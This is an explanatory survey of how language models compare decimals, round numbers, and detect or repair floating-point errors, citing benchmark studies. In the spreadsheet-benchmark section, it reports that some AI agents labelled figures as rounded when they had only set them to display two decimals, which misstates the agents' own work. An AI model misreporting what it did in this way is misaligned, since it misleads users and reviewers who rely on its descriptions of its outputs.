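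Smaller errors make the rest of the study harder to trust. One appendix prints the failing "Q:" prompt as the example of the working format, which matters in a study about formats. A comparison of other models used ten runs each, so every error rate should be a multiple of 10%, but five of the twelve are not. Sandoval also takes a rising probability for the token "9" as a sign that the model is settling on 9.8, but 9.11 starts with the same token.

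Anyone can easily check the basic observation by downloading the model and trying the formats. The repair of one answer is plausible but needs replication on many more pairs of numbers. The explanation based on odd and even attention heads has little support so far.

### Why would 11 beat 8?

One proposed cause is that models represent numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes recovered all the digits of a whole number about 91% of the time, but recovered its value directly less than 1% of the time. The models represented each digit on its own circle, similar to the ten-mark dial that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

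To test whether the model uses these circles, researchers tried to shift one digit five places around its circle, for example to change 375 into 325. The shift produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but about half the results were close to it. The model therefore seems to use the circles, perhaps along with other representations.

Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, and a digit-by-digit representation doesn't by itself explain the error with decimals. Comparing the digits from left to right gives the right answer, because the first digit after the point is 8 in 9.8 and 1 in 9.11. The model makes the error only if it compares the 8 with 11 instead of with the first 1.

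Tokenization could produce that mistake. Ni points out that 9.11 often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 ends in the single token "9", so a model may compare 11 with 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B writes that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) shows an even smaller model avoiding this error by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90 before comparing it with 8.11.

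But tokenization can't fully explain Sandoval's results. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it splits 8.12 the same way as 9.11, yet it answered the comparison with 8.12 correctly. The two numbers presumably also had the same tokens in the "Q:" and "Answer:" formats, but the answer changed. Sandoval suggests that different tokenization may explain why the repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11, but 10 is a single token, just as 9 is.

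Other meanings of the numbers may also interfere. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* (2024) presented Monitor, a tool from the research group Transluce that shows which neurons are active and describes them in words. Transluce had applied it to the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. According to Sandoval, the main suspected causes were neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, and suppressing them reduced the error rate by 21%. This is stronger evidence than an association alone because changing the neurons changed the answers, but many errors remained.

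Interference could explain why a model gets 8.12 right and 9.11 wrong, since only 9.11 is a famous date. It is a weaker explanation for the model's error on 10.11. Sandoval tried to correct the answer by steering eight neurons he had selected himself, but this did not work at all. The evidence fits a mixture of causes better than any single one: the tokens make a whole-number comparison easy, other uses of the numbers encourage it, and the prompt format affects which comparison the model makes.

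### Models that explain the rule and then break it

A model can state the rule for comparing decimals and still not follow it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both called 9.11 larger than 9.9. Claude also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. Borrowing 1 from the units and forgetting to subtract it there would give 0.21. GPT-4o mentioned software versions, although the question was about mathematics.

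When asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly said to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers as a teaching example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger than 9.11. Its answer therefore depended on whether the prompt asked it to compare the numbers or teach the method. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar for addition, where the model's description of its method did not match its internal calculation.

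Zhang also gave an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat, sentences to complete. After "9.11 is a" it favoured words such as "day" and "tragedy", and after "9.9 is a" it favoured "number" and "decimal". This supports the idea of interference, at least for that model.

Zhang also attributes the gap between explaining a task and doing it to the architecture of language models, and says that more data or better prompts would not fix it. The examples are too few to support this claim, and they come from models without tools or a separate reasoning stage. A training experiment is also evidence against it, at least for comparing numbers.

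Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven small open models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), yet probes could recover the right answer from the same models' activations with 93% to 99% accuracy. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, answered 94% correctly. Further training on such comparisons raised the small models' average accuracy from 57% to 92% without changing their architecture, and a version that also rewarded clearer internal comparisons raised it to 95%.

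Two of the small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, ignored the values and almost always chose the second number. A tester who always put the larger number second would have given them nearly perfect scores. In Sandoval's main question, 9.8 always comes first, so swapping the numbers would be a useful check there too. (Llama-3.1 can't simply have been choosing the second number, since it preferred 8.7 to 8.12.)

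### Asking for missing information

When a question is ambiguous, a model can state its reading by answering "as decimals, 9.8 is larger". The two extra words let the user correct a wrong assumption. If a fact is missing, the model should usually ask for it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many 60-centimetre square tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long. Ten tiles fit along the length, but the question doesn't give the width. The user needs 50 tiles if the room is 3 metres wide and 70 if it is 4.2 metres wide.

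Huang and colleagues measured how often models ask for clarification. They made 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a necessary fact or the question itself from existing mathematics problems, then tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini. The models asked for clarification about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% of the time when the prompt also told them to ask if they needed information.

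Even when told that they could ask for clarification, the models did so on at most about 8% of complete problems, where no question was needed. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. When a fact was missing and the models failed to ask for it, they usually wrote more reasoning than on complete problems, in some cases more than twice as much.

Newer models were still far from perfect when they were told they could ask for missing information. In *MIRA-Math*, Al Bateh and Saab (2026) withheld one necessary fact from each of 2,310 problems. A second model supplied the fact only if the model being tested asked for it precisely enough. The table shows results for prompts without solved examples.

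| Model | Did not obtain the fact | Obtained it but answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok-4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of these models at obtaining the fact and the worst at answering. Asking the right question and doing the calculation are evidently separate skills, so a good score on complete problems is weak evidence of how a model will handle incomplete ones. Some of the failures in the first column may be errors by the second model, which had to judge whether a request matched the fact it held.

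*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) found similar behaviour outside mathematics, in AI agents that search for information and write reports. Most often the agents did not notice that a request lacked something important, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing. One possible reason is that agents notice the more serious gaps, which are also harder to guess.

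In finance, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) found that models filled in missing facts with defaults, and sometimes retrieved the right fact but did not use it. It proposes that models label every figure with the interpretation behind it, but did not test this. With such a label, a reader would at least know whether 1.234 means a little over one or more than a thousand.

### How current models do

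None of these studies gives an error rate for 9.8 and 9.11 on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence is Ni's August 2026 test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which included comparing increasingly long decimals. Claude stayed above 90% accuracy up to much longer decimals than the other two. Ni attributes this to differences in tokenization, but the models differ in many other ways.

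Ni also grouped the tasks into those that mainly require reading and comparing numbers and those that require a calculation. On longer numbers, high reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the first group and 29 on the second. Part of this difference is probably because accuracy on the first group started higher, which left less room for improvement.

Today's leading models very probably answer the question correctly in most formats, given that they now solve much harder problems. But the question has been famous since 2024, and newer models have probably seen it and its answer in training. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that a model can compare other decimals than it would have been before then.

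A better test would randomly draw pairs that are ordered one way as decimals and the other way as version numbers, such as 6.4 and 6.27. It would put the larger number first half the time and use the prompt format that users will see. If a model got all 300 pairs in such a test right, the lower bound on its accuracy would be 99% for that format and kind of pair.

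## Rounding: when 2.5 becomes 2 and when it becomes 3

The number 2.5 is equally close to 2 and 3, so rounding it to a whole number requires a convention, and schools, programmers and tax authorities use different ones. A question that leaves out the convention therefore has more than one right answer, like the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. People usually don't notice the ambiguity because the possible answers are so close together.

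### The common rules

| Rule | 2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2.7 | Where programmers meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half up | 3 | 4 | −2 | 3 | `Math.round` in JavaScript |
| Half away from zero | 3 | 4 | −3 | 3 | `ROUND` in Excel, `round` in C |
| Half to even | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3 | `round` in Python |
| Truncation | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 | `int` in Python |

Half up is easy to teach because only the first dropped digit matters, and 5 or more goes up. Half away from zero rounds a refund of 2.5 to the same size as a charge of 2.5. Truncation drops the unwanted digits, which takes the least work and never overstates a positive amount.

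Half to even exists because half up makes totals slightly too high. Suppose a shop rounds many amounts from three decimal places to two, and every last digit is equally common. The losses from the digits 1 to 4 cancel the gains from 6 to 9. Under half up, the digit 5 always adds 0.005, so the average gain is 0.0005 per amount. Half to even rounds about half of these cases down, so the average error is about zero. Truncation loses 0.0045 per amount on average.

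Different authorities set different rounding rules. People who file US income tax returns in whole dollars drop amounts under 50 cents and round amounts from 50 to 99 cents up to the next dollar, so $2.50 becomes $3. The European Union's rules for converting national currencies into euros also round exact halves up. In Britain, a business may round the total value-added tax on an invoice down to a whole penny. IEEE 754, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic, makes half to even the default, and ASTM E29, a standard for reporting test results, also uses it.

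Even a single program can contain two rounding rules. Excel's `ROUND` worksheet function rounds 2.5 to 3, but the `Round` function in VBA, the programming language built into Excel, rounds it to 2. Sometimes the right rule depends on what is being counted, since a school that calculates 4.2 buses needs five.

### Three charges of 0.125

Suppose a phone company charges 0.125 euros for each of three calls and bills in whole cents. The exact total is 0.375 euros.

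| Method | Each charge | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Round each charge half up | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Round each charge half to even | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Round only the total, by either rule | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| Truncate only the total | 0.125 | 0.37 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Both rules give 0.38 in the third row because 8 is even. When the company rounds each charge, half to even is no more accurate than half up, since both totals are off by 1.5 cents, in opposite directions. Half to even removes the bias only if the digit before the 5 is odd about as often as it is even, but three identical charges all round the same way.

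The specification therefore has to include when to round as well as which rule to use. For example, US tax filers who add several amounts for one line keep the cents while adding and round only the total. An invoice that lists three charges of 0.13 and a total of 0.38 looks wrong because the listed charges add up to 0.39, even though every figure on it is rounded half up.

Most test questions can't show which rounding rule a model follows. Only one in ten random three-decimal amounts ends in 5, and rounding half up and rounding half to even give the same result for half of those (0.135 becomes 0.14 under both). In a test of ten random amounts, there is a 60% chance that the two rules give the same answer every time.

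### Why Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67

In Python, `round(0.125, 2)` gives 0.12, as half to even requires. The computer can store 0.125 exactly because it is 1/8, so the tie is real. But `round(2.675, 2)` gives 2.67, even though half up should give 2.68, and so should half to even, since 8 is even.

The cause is that 2.675 has no exact binary form. The nearest value that Python can store is

2.67499999999999982...

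The stored value is just below the halfway point, so 2.67 is closer and the rule for ties doesn't affect the result. Python's decimal module can store 2.675 exactly and rounds it to 2.68 under the same half-to-even rule. Vinod and McCullough (1999) warned economists in *The Numerical Reliability of Econometric Software* that computer arithmetic does not behave like arithmetic on paper and that users can't safely assume their software is accurate.

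If a language model rounds 2.675 to 2.67, the answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it. The model could have truncated the number or predicted what Python would print. As with 0.1 + 0.2, the correct answer depends on whether the user wants Python's output or a price.

### Which rule do language models use?

No published study appears to have tested which rounding rule language models use when the question doesn't name one. Schools mostly teach rounding half up, so a model will probably round 2.5 to 3 if someone simply asks. That answer would be weak evidence of how it rounds on the fortieth line of an invoice, or when it predicts the output of a program.

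A direct test would need ties with an even digit before the 5, such as 2.5 and 0.125, and negative numbers to distinguish rounding half up from rounding half away from zero. It would also need to put the same numbers in different contexts, such as a tax return, a laboratory report and a Python session. Existing benchmarks can't replace such a test, because they mostly score whole calculations and often accept ties rounded either way.

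### The Vancouver Stock Exchange index

The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new index at 1,000 points in January 1982. After a year the index was at 725 instead of 960, and by November 1983 it was at about 525 instead of almost 1,099. In an unpublished note, the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985) quotes the explanation from the *Toronto Star* of 29 November 1983. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places but kept only three, truncating the last digit instead of rounding. The index often changed as many as 3,000 times a day.

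Each update was correct to within a thousandth of a point. The errors accumulated because they all went in the same direction and each update started from the previous truncated value. Someone who checked even a hundred updates separately would have found nothing worth reporting.

Floyd checked whether such small errors could explain such a large loss. If all final digits are equally common, dropping the fourth decimal loses 0.00045 points on average, so it takes about 2,200 updates to lose one point. The whole shortfall would take about 1.28 million updates, or about 2,800 a day over roughly 460 trading days, which fits the newspaper's figure.

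The same assumptions give an estimate of what other rules would have done over 1.28 million updates.

| Rule | Expected error in the index |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 574 points too low |
| Half up | 64 points too high |
| Half to even | typically about a third of a point, in either direction |

Rounding half up does badly here because the calculation stops at four decimals, which makes one value in ten an exact tie. If the exchange had calculated more digits before rounding to three, ties would have been rare and half up would have worked about as well as half to even. Carrying more digits from one update to the next would have been better still.

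### Rounding in the middle of a calculation

Language models can make a similar mistake when they round a number partway through a written calculation. Suppose someone invests $10,000 for 30 years at 5% a year, with interest added monthly. The monthly rate is 0.41666...%, and the investment grows to about $44,677. A model that rounds the rate to 0.42% gets about $45,215, which is 1.2% too much, even though its formula and all its later multiplications are correct.

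Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025) found in *XFINBENCH* that this happens often. Their benchmark contains 4,235 questions based on graduate finance textbooks, and the best text-only model of the 18 they tested was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. They examined 400 of its answers to calculation questions and found that the two main causes of error were rounding at intermediate steps and using wrong or incomplete financial formulas. In 55.2% of the answers, the reasoning was correct and free of both problems. The other 44.8% were not all rounding errors, since they include answers with the wrong formula.

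Both problems appeared in o1's answer to a question about an American option, which the holder may exercise at any time before it expires. A standard way to value such an option is to build a tree of possible share prices and work through it step by step. o1 ignored the possibility of early exercise and rounded while building the tree, where later values depend on earlier ones.

Small numerical differences also affect the benchmark's scores. On calculation questions without tables, o1 matched the reference answer exactly 34.2% of the time and came within 0.5% of it 62.0% of the time. For human experts, the figures were 63.8% and 77.6%. So 27.8% of o1's answers and 13.8% of the experts' were close but not exact. Some of these near misses may come from rounding in the answer key, because a solver who keeps every digit can fail an exact match if the textbook's solution used rounded intermediate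 values.

### What a tolerance lets through

Graders usually accept answers within some distance of the reference so that they don't fail answers over harmless rounding. The size of this tolerance is a hidden part of the specification. The investment answer above, with its 1.2% error, would fail under a 0.5% tolerance but pass under a 5% one.

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) generates financial problems from 290 templates, including one for compound interest, and compares a model's intermediate results and final answer with those of a program. It allows a 5% difference for rounding and for errors carried forward, citing the auditing convention that deviations below 5% are generally immaterial. But auditors apply that threshold to a base figure such as a company's earnings, and it is much less suitable for checking a loan calculation.

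A 5% tolerance can hide the wrong method. Suppose a model is asked what $10,000 grows to at 5% compound interest but calculates simple interest, which pays nothing on earlier interest.

| Years | Compound interest (correct) | Simple interest (wrong) | Error | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11,025 | $11,000 | 0.2% | yes |
| 7 | $14,071 | $13,500 | 4.1% | yes |
| 8 | $14,775 | $14,000 | 5.2% | no |

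The model's final answers would be marked correct for any whole number of years up to seven. FinChain also compares the wording of the steps, which might reveal the mistake, but a benchmark that scored only final answers would miss it.

In medicine, an error of 5% can change a decision. A true body mass index of 24.5 is below 25, the usual threshold for overweight, but a 5% tolerance would also accept 25.7. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) criticised MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of calculations from patient notes, for using this tolerance. They removed 108 faulty cases, leaving 940, and had a language model separately check each answer's formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final result. They counted an answer as correct only if it passed all four checks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

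Part of this 19-point fall occurs because the new method also rejects answers that reach an acceptable number with the wrong formula or the wrong patient data. The grader also makes errors. On a sample of 46 questions, its arithmetic judgements matched those of medical experts 88.1% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Wang and colleagues also counted error types for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of numbers shows errors in ordinary written reasoning. The second shows errors when they supplied the relevant formula and had the model write Python code for the calculation. One answer can contain several errors.

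| Type of error | Written reasoning | With formula and code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 |
| Missing value | 308 | 131 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 | 43 |
| Rounding or precision | 11 | 22 |

Rounding accounts for fewer than one in 200 of the errors in the first column, which seems to contradict the findings for o1. But Wang and colleagues counted a rounding error only if rounding alone put the final number outside the tolerance. When a weak model usually picks the wrong formula, rounding is rarely the only problem with its answer. This may also be why rounding errors doubled with formulas and code, while every other type became less common. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to their stricter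 tolerance. Both counts are small enough for grading mistakes to matter.

### When a stricter tolerance fails a correct method

For their own grading, Wang and colleagues set the tolerance by how many decimal places the model gives. An answer with one decimal place may be off by up to 0.05, and an answer with two or more by up to 0.005. If the exact result is 10.654, the answer 10.7 passes with an error of 0.046, while 10.66 fails with an error of 0.006. This makes sense if a second decimal place implies greater precision, but a model that hasn't been told the rule may lose marks for giving the more accurate answer.

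A sound method can also give an answer outside the narrow tolerance. Laboratories report creatinine, a waste product used to assess the kidneys, in two units. Some clinicians convert between them with a factor of 88.4 and others with 88.42. The choice changes a kidney function estimate of 75 by about 0.02, which has no medical significance but is more than three times the tolerance.

When a result is exactly halfway between two rounded values, this grading accepts either. For example, 10.645 becomes 10.65 if you round half up and 10.64 if you round half to even, and each is exactly 0.005 away. Accepting both is fair when the question doesn't specify a rounding rule, but the score then can't show which rule the model used.

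### Rounded values and rounded displays

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, distinguish the final number from the way an agent reached it. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which AI agents build financial models from scratch. An answer counts as correct if it rounds to the reference value at the required precision or differs from it by at most one part in a million. If both numbers are rounded, a difference of one unit in the last decimal place is also accepted.

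The one-unit allowance accepts both rounding half up and rounding half to even, which is sensible because the agents' instructions don't specify a rule for ties. It also accepts truncation. Truncating to three decimals gives a result at most 0.001 away from the correctly rounded one, so every individual update of the Vancouver index would have passed.

To keep such errors from accumulating, a separate criterion requires full precision in intermediate calculations, except where a quantity comes in whole units, such as employees, or where a contract or the instructions require rounding. Two more criteria require sensible precision in the final figures and a nearby note explaining the rounding. Together, the three make up only 1% of the total score.

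Rounding is not among the five main causes of wrong results that Poeltl and colleagues identified, even though the best agent got all the answers right on only 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or harder. Misread instructions caused 44% of the failures and poor professional judgement caused 28%. Spreadsheets probably help prevent rounding errors, because they carry about 15 digits from cell to cell unless someone inserts a rounding function. The one-unit allowance would also hide some small rounding errors.

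Some agents misdescribed what they had done. Claude Fable 5.1 often labelled figures as "rounded to $0.01" when it had only set the cells to display two decimals. In one workbook, none of the 12,483 formulas under such a label rounded anything. GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake in one of the two products in which the researchers tested it. Claude Opus 5 correctly wrote that figures were "shown to" a given precision.

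The instructions may be part of the cause. They recommended the label "$mm, rounded to $0.01mm" for amounts in millions of dollars. An agent that copied this label but kept full precision, as the grading required, would have mislabeled its figures.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the displayed figure. Three cells that each contain 0.125 can appear as 0.13 above a total of 0.38, although the displayed figures add up to 0.39. In the 1992 election in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, the Greens had 4.97% of the vote, just short of the 5% needed to enter parliament. The software printed this to one decimal place as 5.0%, so they seemed to have reached the threshold. According to *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?*, officials had used that software for years without anyone noticing that it rounded up.

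## Models that check and rewrite floating-point code

A program rounds after almost every operation, not only when it displays a result. Two algebraically equal formulas can therefore give very different answers, and a formula copied correctly from a textbook can fail on some inputs. A language model could help by spotting such failures in code or rewriting the formula to avoid them. Two studies from 2026 tested models on these tasks, and neither task was easy to grade.

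### Four common faults

| Fault | Example | Exact result | Double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | (10^100 + 1) − 10^100 | 1 | 0 |
| Overflow | e^1000 | about 2 × 10^434 | infinity |
| Underflow | 10^(−200) × 10^(−200) | 10^(−400) | 0 |
| Unsafe equality test | Add 0.1 ten times. Does the total equal 1? | yes | no |

Cancellation happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Their leading digits cancel, and rounding errors from earlier steps can make up much of what remains. The example in the table comes from *What is Error?*, part of the manual for Herbie, a conventional tool that rewrites formulas to make them more accurate. Adding 1 to 10^100 has no effect in double precision, so the subtraction gives 0.

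The largest double-precision number is about 1.8 × 10^308, and anything much larger overflows to infinity. Positive numbers below about 2.2 × 10^(−308) lose digits, and the very smallest become 0. Rounding also makes equality tests unsafe. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, and adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so a loop that adds 0.1 until the total equals 1 never stops.

By default, none of these faults produces a warning.

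### The quadratic formula and Rump's expression

The roots of ax² + bx + c = 0 are

(−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a.

A program that uses the quadratic formula returns exactly −2 and −3 for x² + 5x + 6 = 0. Cook (2018), in *The quadratic formula and low-precision arithmetic*, tried x² + 10^8x + 1 = 0. The root near −100,000,000 was correct, but the other was −7.45 × 10^(−9) instead of −10^(−8), an error of about 25%.

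The square root in this example should be 10^8 − 2 × 10^(−8). Near 10^8, double-precision numbers are about 1.49 × 10^(−8) apart, so the closest one is 10^8 − 1.49 × 10^(−8). This is an excellent approximation of the square root, but the formula then subtracts 10^8, which leaves −1.49 × 10^(−8) instead of −2 × 10^(−8), and halves the result.

The algebraically equivalent formula 2c / (−b ∓ √(b² − 4ac)) gets the small root right but the large root wrong by 34%, because it now subtracts nearly equal numbers when computing the large root. A programmer who checked only the root that used to be wrong would think the new formula had fixed the problem. Cook's solution is to use a different formula for each root. Goualard (2023) reviewed existing solvers in *The Ins and Outs of Solving Quadratic Equations with Floating-Point Arithmetic* and found that most were flawed in some way.

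The textbook formula works well when the coefficients are of similar size, as in most school problems. But its accuracy is 17.6% in Herbie's *Quadratic roots, wide range*, where each coefficient can lie anywhere between about 5 × 10^(−32) and 2 × 10^31. When the roots are real, such a wide range usually makes b² far larger than 4ac, and the formula is inaccurate in that case.

More precision helps with the quadratic formula, but it is not always enough. Siegfried Rump devised the expression

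333.75y⁶ + x²(11x²y² − y⁶ − 121y⁴ − 2) + 5.5y⁸ + x/(2y),

to be evaluated at x = 77617 and y = 33096. Cook ran it in three formats.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Single precision (32 bits) | −1.86 × 10^30 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | −1.18 × 10^21 |
| Quadruple precision (128 bits) | 1.1726 |
| Exact answer | −0.8274 |

The terms before the last one add up to exactly −2, but the program computes this sum by cancelling 37-digit numbers. Splitting the expression into two parts gives values that agree to 36 figures. Quadruple precision holds only 34, so the program loses the −2 and returns x/(2y) alone, which is 1.1726. Someone who ran only the most precise version would see a number of plausible size with the wrong sign.

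### How much do developers know?

*Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?* (Dinda and Hetland, 2018) reports a survey of 199 people, mostly researchers and software engineers in science and engineering. The main quiz had 15 true-or-false questions about how floating-point arithmetic behaves. Participants got 8.5 right on average, compared with the 7.5 expected from guessing.

That comparison is a little harsh, because participants could also answer "don't know", which scored no points. When they gave a definite answer, they were right about 68% of the time, though some of the gaps were large.

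| Question | Correct answer | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a == a always true? | no | 16.6% | 76.9% |
| Does 1.0/0.0 give something other than "not a number"? | yes, infinity | 11.6% | 76.4% |
| Is ((a + b) − a) == b always true? | no | 80.4% | 6.0% |
| Does the program get a signal by default when a result is exceptional? | no | 69.3% | 10.1% |

The first of these fails only for NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation such as 0/0. About a third of participants were not maximally suspicious of a simulation that had produced a NaN at some point. Experience helped, but even people who had written programs of over a million lines missed about 4 of the 15 questions.

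Neither of the 2026 studies gave its tasks to people, so they don't directly compare developers with models. However, the survey suggests that many users couldn't judge for themselves whether a model's diagnosis was right.

### Finding faults by reading the code

Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, gave 17 models 90 C programs, each 10 to 30 lines long. Pairing the programs with input values produced 1,130 samples. For each sample, the model had to name every error that would occur, from a list of six: the four faults above, division by zero and NaN, or answer "no error" if there were none. The answer key came from FPChecker, a conventional tool that monitors a program as it runs.

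The score combines missed errors and false alarms. If TP is the number of labels the model assigned correctly, FP the number it assigned wrongly and FN the number it missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For example, a model that reports 12 cancellations, of which 8 are real, and misses 2 others scores 16 / (16 + 4 + 2), or 0.73. A perfect score is 1. A model would score 0.90 if it found 90% of the errors and one in ten of its reports was false.

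The best recent models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 27B, scored above 0.90. Averages across all 17 models were lower, at 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. Because some of the models date back to 2023, these averages are a better guide to which errors are hard than to what current models can do.

The ranking makes sense because a zero in a denominator is often visible in the code, while finding cancellation requires a model to work out that two computed values will be nearly equal. Models also tended to miss overflow in the middle of a calculation when the final result was in range. If x is 10^200, for instance, √(x²) should be x, but x² overflows first.

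The wording of the prompt made a big difference. Taldir and colleagues compared three prompts on two models.

| Prompt | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the errors | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Names and definitions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Names, definitions and a request to explain each answer | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Gemma scored 0.35 on this benchmark with the first prompt, lower than the score of about 0.39 that a program would get by answering "no error" every time. Part of the improvement from definitions probably doesn't reflect greater skill at arithmetic, because "cancellation" has no single agreed threshold, and a model that hasn't been told which one the answer key uses will lose marks for a reasonable judgement. Definitions also led Gemma to report unsafe comparisons too often, but asking for explanations largely corrected this.

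### A planted bug in a large program

Short test programs are easier to read than real software, so Taldir and colleagues also planted a bug in LULESH, a physics simulation used to test supercomputers. The file and the prompt came to about 60,000 tokens. They gave it to three Gemini models in three versions:

| Planted expression | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
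| (a − a)/(a − a) | correct | correct | correct |
| (a + b)/(c + d), with constants chosen so that both sums are 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| The same, with values computed by the program | wrong | correct | correct |

All three expressions reduce to 0/0, which is NaN. In its one failure, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer identified the zero denominator but not the zero numerator, and labeled the error division by zero.

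Finding one bad line in a file that long is useful, but the first version can be recognised by its pattern, without any calculation. Because every version contained a bug, the test cannot measure the false-alarm rate for large programs. That rate matters because a developer who has to check fifty warnings to find one real fault may stop reading them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Taldir and colleagues examined gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models, and found 86 samples on which it disagreed with FPChecker. The model was right on 28 of them. FPChecker had missed tests for inequality (which are as unsafe as tests for equality), invalid inputs to library functions such as logarithms, and cancellation inside a combined multiply-and-add instruction. The researchers modified the test programs so that FPChecker would catch these errors, and the published scores use the corrected answer key.

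This is a good way to find mistakes in an answer key, but it can only find those where the model disagrees with the key. If the model and FPChecker both missed an error, the model's answer would still count as correct.

The researchers did not change the labels for two other kinds of disagreement. FPChecker reports some cancellations that do not harm the final result, and these still count as errors. It also reports nothing when ordinary rounding gradually ruins a result without triggering any of the six labels. Herbgrind, which measures output accuracy, found samples of this kind that had lost 26 to 62 bits. One of them, Rump's expression, is still labelled "no error", so a model that warns about it is marked wrong.

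Taldir and colleagues kept these labels because they wanted to measure whether particular events occur, not whether the final answer is accurate. That specification is consistent, but most users have a different one in mind. Someone who asks whether a program is numerically safe would want to be told about Rump's expression, so a high F1-score is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can answer that question.

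### Repairing a formula

Herbie, the conventional tool, starts by trying a formula on random inputs. It then finds the operations that cause most of the error and replaces them using series expansions and a database of algebraic rules (Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2015). It can also join several formulas with if-statements and use each one for the inputs it suits best.

One of Herbie's standard examples is √(x + 1) − √x, which loses accuracy to cancellation when x is large. At x = 10^16, double precision gives 0 instead of 5 × 10^(−9). Multiplying and dividing by the sum of the two roots gives 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x), which has no subtraction. Herbie raises the accuracy from 53.2% to 99.7%. These percentages are the average share of correct bits, but most results are either almost perfect or almost useless, so they are roughly the share of inputs that give a usable answer.

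Experts also need this kind of help. UW PLSE's *Herbie, the Numerical Compiler* (2024) describes how Herbie led to a better formula for the inverse hyperbolic sine in Rust's standard library. The developers had translated the textbook formula directly into code, and the result was inaccurate for inputs smaller than 1 or larger than 10^150.

In early 2025, Panchekha, one of Herbie's creators, compared the tool with OpenAI's models on 11 expressions in *Does O3 beat a specalized numeric compiler?* The model o3-mini-high reached 100% accuracy on six of them. It rewrote e^x / (e^x − 1) as −1 / expm1(−x), where expm1 is a library function that calculates e^x − 1 accurately. This is better than Herbie's answer, e^x / expm1(x). At x = 1000, for example, Herbie's version divides infinity by infinity, while the model's correctly gives 1.

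The model did much worse on three expressions from real code and research papers. On one of them, its rewrite was 28% accurate, compared with 44% for the original and 96% for Herbie's version. Panchekha suspected that models could recall the answers to some of the textbook problems.

### A larger comparison

To avoid that problem, Nguyen, Gulzar and Sundararajah (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expression in Scientific Software*, built new expressions by substituting Herbie's benchmark formulas into one another. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and three older models on 2,037 of these expressions.

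Herbie improved 93.7% of the expressions and the models improved 67.2%. The models also improved 61.2% of the about 130 expressions that Herbie could not, but that is only about 80 expressions, or 4% of the total. However, the models produced a more accurate version than Herbie's for 489 expressions, or 24%.

The models did especially badly on expressions with long constants. Herbie improved 88.1% of the 277 such expressions, while no model improved more than 22%. gpt-oss-120b splits the constant −5.99633501014107895267e1 into 12 tokens. Herbie keeps the constant unchanged, but a model has to copy every token correctly, because one wrong digit changes the value of the whole expression.

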